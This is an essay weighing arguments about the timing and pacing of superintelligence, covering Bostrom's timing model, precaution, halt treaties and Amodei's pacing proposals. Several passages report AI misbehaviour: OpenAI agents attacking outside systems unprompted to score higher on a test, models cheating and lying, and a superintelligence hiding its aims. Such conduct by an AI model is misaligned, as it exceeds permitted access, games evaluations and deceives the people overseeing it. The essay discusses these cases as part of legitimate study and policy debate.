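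### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, now argues for fairly short delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die.

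He considers only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone would lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

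That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant percentage each year and works out how long to wait. Bostrom's results without any discounting of the future include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
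| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The full range of waits is much wider than the table shows. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best policy is never to launch. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes distant centuries count for less, and a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year then justifies a wait of 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best policy returns to launching immediately.

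Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting by assuming that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, and most people alive today will die decades from now.

This matters a great deal for short delays. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and k the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's assumptions imply that society should launch once the risk has fallen to

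(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this means launching once the chance of killing everyone has dropped to 19%. Replacing his death rate with the actual one lowers that threshold to about 6% and, if the risk starts at 20%, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The best wait is actually somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still much longer than eight months.

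Bostrom also says that he leaves out future generations. For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, the danger of waiting is that humanity perishes in the meantime, which is much less likely than any one person dying. If humanity's chance of perishing while it waits is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% a year, then by the same reasoning it should launch when the AI risk is about 1%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder studied this version and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is worrying if they make the decision.

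The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient accepts the risk for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence imposes it on everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. He thinks policy should perhaps give extra weight to the worst off, which would favour speed. Someone who thinks seventy years is a full life would give more weight to the young and wait longer. Bostrom rejects that view and cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

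In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does advise moving quickly towards the capability, but he would consider a brief pause before full deployment, and he denies that his models are enough to decide any policy.

### Can faster growth be safer?

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now works in investment, argue that speed can protect future generations too. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they distinguish the risk of living with dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, from the risk of developing new technology.

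The danger a technology poses depends on how long people live with it. Suppose the world must pass through a period with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. If that period lasts a century, the total risk is about 18%. If faster progress shortens it to fifty years, the risk is under 10%. Halting progress during the period would be the worst choice, because a 0.2% annual risk compounds to 98% over two thousand years.

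This works only if a safer period lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because people should be willing to give up more consumption to reduce risk as they get richer. Each extra dollar matters less to them, and their lives are worth more. Danger could then rise at first and later fall as technology improves. This argument relies on the same diminishing returns to consumption that make Jones's rich society cautious.

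According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier draft because it treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which danger depends on technology, which they believe answers his objection. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) raised a difficulty that the new model doesn't resolve, which is that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest and may keep doing so however rich they become.

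Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that their result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. In one of their examples, danger is proportional to the level of technology, while safety measures improve only with time and cut danger by a factor of (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. AI development looks much like this example if models improve faster while alignment research, laws and public institutions do not speed up. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) uses the paper to present faster AI as the solution to AI risk, but the paper's main result concerns faster progress in all technology.

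Speed helps less with the danger of developing something new, and the danger of a first misaligned superintelligence is mostly of this kind. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner doesn't change the total. If running many at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth raises the total, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. A December 2025 version of their *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Like Verdon's point about asteroids, this counts against permanent stagnation far more than against spending a few extra years on one especially dangerous step.

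### What AI has delivered so far

All these calculations depend on how many deaths AI would prevent, and how soon. Some benefits have already arrived. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and biologists use these predictions in research on diseases and drugs. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 57 million miles. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost some.

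Finding more cancers may not prevent deaths, Waymo was assessing its own cars, and 71 patients is a very small sample. Most of these systems are also specialised, so a pause in training frontier models would leave the mammogram software and driverless cars in use. Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" is therefore too broad. The better argument for frontier models is that they can speed up every kind of research. In February, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 445* that AI systems had solved frontier mathematical proofs. But testing a drug in people takes years, whereas a computer can check a proof quickly.

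The largest benefits are still forecasts or assumptions. Amodei forecasts cures for most major diseases. Jones assumes 10% growth, five times America's average over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Bostrom assumes the 1,400-year lifespan, and he doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach patients around the world. People often die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases. Where trials, money or a shortage of clinics limit progress, delaying AI by a year delays the cure by less than a year, and a proportionally smaller gain in safety is enough to justify the delay.

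## Precaution and the case for stopping

Anyone who weighs the losses from delay against the risk of extinction needs a figure for that risk, and Jones admits that he made his figures up. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding what to do without a reliable figure, and they call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. People who want to stop AI development don't always name the principle, but they reason in much the same way.

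### Weak and strong precaution

German scientists and officials developed the principle in the 1970s, when forests were dying and they suspected air pollution. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, and it entered German law with the Clean Air Act of 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists what the German version involved, including monitoring for early signs of harm and keeping the cost of a measure in proportion to its likely benefit.

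Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. They agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This lets governments act on incomplete evidence while still considering the cost.

The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to introduce a technology. They must first show that it is safe, and if the evidence is inconclusive, they may not introduce it. The economist John Quiggin (2023), in a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, notes that most people accept this rule for new medicines but few would want it for restaurant menus.

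Asbestos shows why people want such rules. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when earlier exposure was killing about 3,000 people a year. The European Environment Agency collected fourteen histories of this kind. Its editors also asked industry for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, and found none they considered suitable. That is weak evidence that precaution rarely goes wrong, because it is hard to count the people who die for lack of a product that never reached the market.

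### Andreessen's claim about nuclear power

The precautionary principle grew out of concern about air pollution in Germany, where nuclear law combined precaution with support for nuclear power. This history contradicts Andreessen's claim that the principle was "invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power".

Germany's Atomic Energy Act dates from December 1959, according to the environment ministry (BMUV) page *Constitution and Laws*. Under the act, a reactor needed a licence, and its builder had to take "every necessary precaution" that current science and technology allowed. In the 1970s a farmer sued to stop a fast breeder reactor less than a mile from his land at Kalkar. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the licensing rules. It noted that parliament had chosen to promote nuclear energy, and held that officials could license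 a reactor even if they couldn't be absolutely certain it would cause no future damage. However, the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it had to be for officials to grant a licence.

Andreessen would have a stronger case if he claimed that excessive caution later held nuclear power back. Germany, for example, finished building the Kalkar reactor but never ran it. Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have, so countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost lives as a result.

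### The argument from ruin

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors tried to work out when precaution should override everything else. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve it for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. If an action carries a probability p of ruin and people repeat it n times, the chance that ruin happens at some point is

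1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Each risk looks reasonable on its own, but with p at one in ten thousand, the cumulative chance is about 10% after a thousand repetitions, 63% after ten thousand and 99% after fifty thousand.

Large gains do not reduce the risk of ruin from repeated bets. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes all his money on a bet with a 90% chance of doubling it and a 10% chance of losing it. Each round multiplies his expected wealth by 1.8, so after twenty rounds it is about 127,000 times what he started with. That average comes entirely from the case in which he wins every round, since a single loss leaves him with nothing. The chance that he still has any money is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, after twenty rounds and about 0.5% after fifty.

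Taleb and colleagues add that human extinction would be permanent, so they treat the harm as infinite, which means that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. They also argue that people who distrust forecasts should be more careful, since greater uncertainty makes ruin more likely. This is a good answer to Andreessen's complaint that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis, because a decisive test for ruin would come too late to be useful.

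But ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking risks that don't shrink fast enough. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half as much as the one before, the total risk is only about 2%, however long people continue. The formula fits a long race, in which every more capable model brings a new risk. It fits less well for a single decision to build superintelligence, which depends on how large that one risk is.

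Treating extinction as infinite harm causes another problem, because a one-in-a-billion chance of it becomes exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from the natural variations that life on earth has survived for three billion years. They also limit the principle to harm that can spread across the world, so it applies to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants, but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents stay local.

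Quiggin also supports precaution, but he thinks those same crops met its standard. He writes that after biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering, research showed fairly convincingly that food from modified crops was as safe as any other. So people who accept the argument from ruin still have to judge whether a particular technology could cause ruin.

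### If waiting is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. Every choice carries some risk to health or safety, including the choice to do nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids every choice. A regulator who applied it to nuclear power would have to reject both the reactor and the coal plant that would run in its place. With AI, companies can't prove that a new model is harmless, and nobody can prove that holding it back will cause no deaths.

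In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) replies that shifting the burden of proof is useful in practice because it requires companies to research the dangers of what they sell. That works for medicines, where a regulator knows which product is being assessed and what a good study looks like. It works less well if nobody knows what study would show that a superintelligence is safe.

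Taleb's narrower rule largely avoids Sunstein's objection, since it forbids inaction only if inaction could also end in ruin. But waiting also carries a risk of extinction, which safe AI might lower. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin therefore has to estimate which course makes it less likely, though the rule was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropian movement, proposed the opposite default in *The Proactionary Principle*, which he circulated on the Extropians' mailing list in November 2005. He puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He asks them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm, and to prefer measures proportionate to the size and probability of the danger.

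More's demand for proportion is close to the German rule of 1974, and a supporter of the Rio Declaration could accept most of it. They would disagree mainly about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. More's default is better for a phone app, which its maker can withdraw if it does harm. It is much worse when a mistake can't be undone, because critics may be unable to prove their case before it happens. A sensible rule would therefore put the burden of proof on critics for reversible mistakes and on developers for irreversible ones.

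Quiggin isn't convinced by predictions of an AI apocalypse, but he hasn't seen a convincing argument that one can't happen, so he would prefer to slow AI development, if possible, until people understand the consequences.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone will die.

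Advocates of stopping argue that training a model to behave well may not give it the aims its developers intended. Evolution, for example, shaped people to seek high-calorie food, yet people invented calorie-free sweeteners. They believe a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would still have reasons to gather resources and prevent interference. It would, they argue, win any conflict with humans, and its developers would have no second attempt.

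Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, make a case for a halt that does not require such certainty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. Their case depends on four claims: superintelligence may come soon, nobody can yet align it reliably, a failure would be irreversible, and a halt would leave people safer than carrying on.

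**Superintelligence may come soon.** Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Critics answer that superintelligence isn't coming soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection to one proposed slowdown and, in some ways, the best. If superintelligence is thirty years away, a halt today would deny people decades of better tools and protect them from very little. But models already write most of the software at the leading AI firms, so a confident forecast of thirty years is hard to defend. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before a dangerous ability appears because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when one will. Someone less sure of the danger could draw a weaker conclusion, that governments should be ready to slow or stop development if they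 need to.

**Nobody can align it reliably.** Some of the evidence comes from today's models. Users get around their safeguards, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve harder ones in time. Amodei disagrees. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

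The best objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they treat an unreliable method as one that is sure to fail. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, examine its workings and retrain it. Some also hope to have AI do much of the research on alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on. The evidence supports a serious risk, but it falls well short of showing that everyone will die.

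**A failure would be irreversible.** A misaligned system that still depends on people to run its power stations and chip factories could not safely get rid of them. Weaker systems might also fail visibly first, giving a warning, and Verdon expects AIs of similar strength to keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would hide its aims until it no longer needed anyone. AIs trained by similar methods may also share faults, in which case having many of them is little protection. A warning helps only if companies stop in response, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to patch the fault and continue.

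The claim that a halt would be safer doesn't follow from the other claims, because it depends on who stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt with inspections, which is the hardest kind to obtain.

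### What campaigners have asked for

Advocates of halting AI development have become more specific since 2023. Their early requests were short public appeals, while the later ones describe how governments would carry out a halt.

| Request | What would stop | For how long | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The pause was to be verifiable, but the letter named no method |
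| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | No method |
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Training above a fixed amount of computation, and research leading towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence work |
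| Plan A, July 2026 | All new training at first, then whatever methods governments agree to ban | A temporary pause, then slow growth, with superintelligence in about 2040 | Declared data centres, monitored chips and published research |

No major company announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Yudkowsky had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement, but no government has banned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what such a ban would involve.

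Under the proposal, a coalition led by America and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would start well below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that was close to the frontier in 2025. People could still use existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

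To enforce the limit, inspectors would track the specialised chips that AI companies train on. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation. Anyone trying to reach it secretly in less time would need many more chips, which are harder to hide.

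A limit on computation loses its effect if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring. They therefore also want to ban some research. They call such bans "normally a bad idea", but think this one could be narrow, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

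The halt would end when alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. The authors acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not yet exist, and set out smaller steps that could come first.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose executive director Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, prefer Plan A, a slowdown that begins with a pause. In their scenario *AI 2040*, which they offer as a recommendation, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, America and China declare their computing hardware, and the world stops training new models while the two countries negotiate. Training then resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access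 to their models, but not to release the weights. Governments can then object to a dangerous method and agree to ban it.

Plan A argues that a full halt to AI development probably wouldn't last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years, and the paper says even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It favors letting AI advance slowly under good conditions over having the race restart under worse ones. It says a full halt would be preferable if the deal were likely to last and if building more capable AI early in the deal did little for safety.

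Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He accepts it because he thinks every alternative is riskier, and he does not follow a rule against taking any risk of ruin. The authors also gave Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. In December 2026 Lifland, one of their colleagues, was still recommending either Plan A or the draft agreement. If China refused both, he would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

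### Could anyone enforce it?

Verdon argues that countries would cheat on a pause because they would gain so much from cheating. Large training runs are hard to hide, though. They need thousands of expensive chips, a few companies make nearly all of those chips, and the data centres use a lot of electricity. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring hardware would add at most 1% to the cost of a new one. Harack (2025) also concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there are workable ways to verify agreements on AI. He is less hopeful about mobile devices such as weapons, where inspection would meet severe political resistance.

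Research is much harder to police than chips, since a new algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and spies. If a country breaks the agreement openly, the authors propose sanctions and, if those fail, stronger measures to disrupt the country's project. A large country might go to war rather than accept such disruption, and the authors admit they can't predict how well enforcement would work.

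### Computing power that piles up

A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a five-year pause would end with 32 times as much computing power as it began with, and whoever resumed training first could make a sudden jump in capability. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter carried little of this risk because it was only six months long.

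Plan A is more exposed, because it calls for building data centres throughout the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that banned methods would pile up as well. Companies would have to publish new algorithms even if governments then forbade their use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them almost at once. Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

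Plan A's unusual answer is to have China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its own in Mongolia, where each side's rival could reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers before the other could seize them. Leaders would have to destroy some of the most valuable equipment in the world during a crisis, and a country that expected to win the race would be tempted to wait. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if the threat to destroy them is reliable.

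Scher and colleagues would reduce the danger by restricting research so that fewer forbidden methods accumulate. They would still let existing chips stay in use, and concede that this might let a country break out quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

### A temporary halt that never ends

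The 2025 statement and the draft agreement set no end date for a halt. Both require scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe before the halt can end, and some scientists may never agree. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for early cures would have reasons to keep the halt in place. If it became permanent, people alive today would lose whatever extra years of life Bostrom hopes superintelligence would bring.

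A halt to research can be temporary. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain genetic engineering experiments, and at Asilomar the following year they replaced the halt with safety rules. But they were a small group with little money at stake, and they could test their precautions in a laboratory, whereas AI developers have no comparable test for a system more intelligent than they are.

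Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can be confident of solving alignment quickly, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if they can. They add that centralising chips and monitoring researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think it would be worse if one to ten people controlled a superintelligence.

Governments could instead make a halt expire unless they voted to renew it, which would put the burden of proof back on the people who want restrictions. An expiry date would make a permanent halt less likely, but every company would also know how long it had to stockpile chips.

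## Slowing the frontier without stopping

Advocates of pacing want AI companies to keep training better models, but more slowly. This avoids having to decide when to end a halt, but someone would still have to set the pace. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares the idea to flattening a curve. Development would speed up when people were comfortable with security, and slow down when going any faster threatened to overwhelm institutions.

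A six-month pause and a year at half speed both delay AI by six months. The slower year lets safety researchers study each new model as it arrives, whereas a pause limits them to models that already exist. But a pause is easier to check, because any large training run an inspector finds is a violation. There is no agreed definition of half speed for AI, which Leicht considers the main obstacle to pacing. If supporters don't work out the details in advance, he expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later.

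### Why opponents of a pause came to favour slowing

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Amodei writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

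Altman's tone changed in July 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for caution, citing early evidence suggesting that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

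More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July, Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a passage Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

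### Amodei's argument

Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but people still set the priorities and judge the results, and the company expects bottlenecks to make overall progress rise more slowly than its researchers' output of code.

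His second reason is the July incident. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a group of agents with the same aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm. He reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and wants every frontier company to act as if the July incident had been its own.

From these two points he forecasts that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast depends on models becoming much more capable while their alignment stays about as bad and network defenders fail to keep up. The July incident is good evidence of the bad alignment, but it provides little evidence about how well defenders will do.

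Someone could accept both reasons and still doubt that slowing down would help. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, points out in assessing the July statement that showing automated AI research is close and dangerous does not by itself show that pacing is a good response. Amodei answers that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong in training. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

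His comparison with bacteria could also be an argument against slowing now. If the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, the models of 2026 may look just as primitive in 2029, and it would be better to slow down then. The best reply is that current models already cheat, deceive and break into computers, which are the behaviours researchers need to understand. Waiting for an ideal model to study is also risky if nobody can tell when a dangerous one will arrive.

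In Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, the best wait depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. At a 20% risk, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years if safety research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. If current models have made safety research more productive, they have also strengthened the case for delay at that level of risk. Bostrom himself supports slowing only for a possible brief pause before full deployment, so he would agree with Amodei only if that stage is near.

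### Three steps and five principles

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
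3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps are proposals that no company could carry out alone.

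The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines five principles for an American law:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
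4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government would pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that cross certain thresholds of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

All five are proposals. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure rather than secret decisions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei adds that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. Under his proposals, a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

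Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

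### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis did next

After his endorsement, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators the same level of access as employees. He also said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company, Berkowitz reported. Anthropic went ahead with its own stock market listing in November.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings,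 mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI decides what each team may see based on what the assessment requires, whereas an employee could look around more freely. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

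The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman also described three possible methods of pacing to his staff, but it doubted that the frontier companies would easily agree on one.

Musk proposed that rivals test each other's models, and Hassabis proposed a standards body. Their companies, SpaceX and Google, later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported the deadline in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). These measures may make models safer, but they don't require companies to develop them more slowly.

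### Should a company set the pace?

Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But he objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race design the rules for it. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require competitors to adopt practices that it already follows, and that Anthropic could revise its promises whenever they became inconvenient.

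Karpf concentrates on the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries from investors in the company, they are hardly independent, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there.

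Apollo's agreement gives Karpf some support, because the company under examination controls part of the evidence. His complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing. Amodei asked governments from the beginning to require evaluators, and his November outline adds licensed testers and a power to block models. An evaluator who can report to an agency with that power is much closer to a bank supervisor. The question of who pays the evaluators remains, but a law could settle it by charging every frontier company a fee and letting the agency choose and pay the evaluators.

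Karpf would rather begin with existing law. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is not enough by itself.

### The antitrust suit

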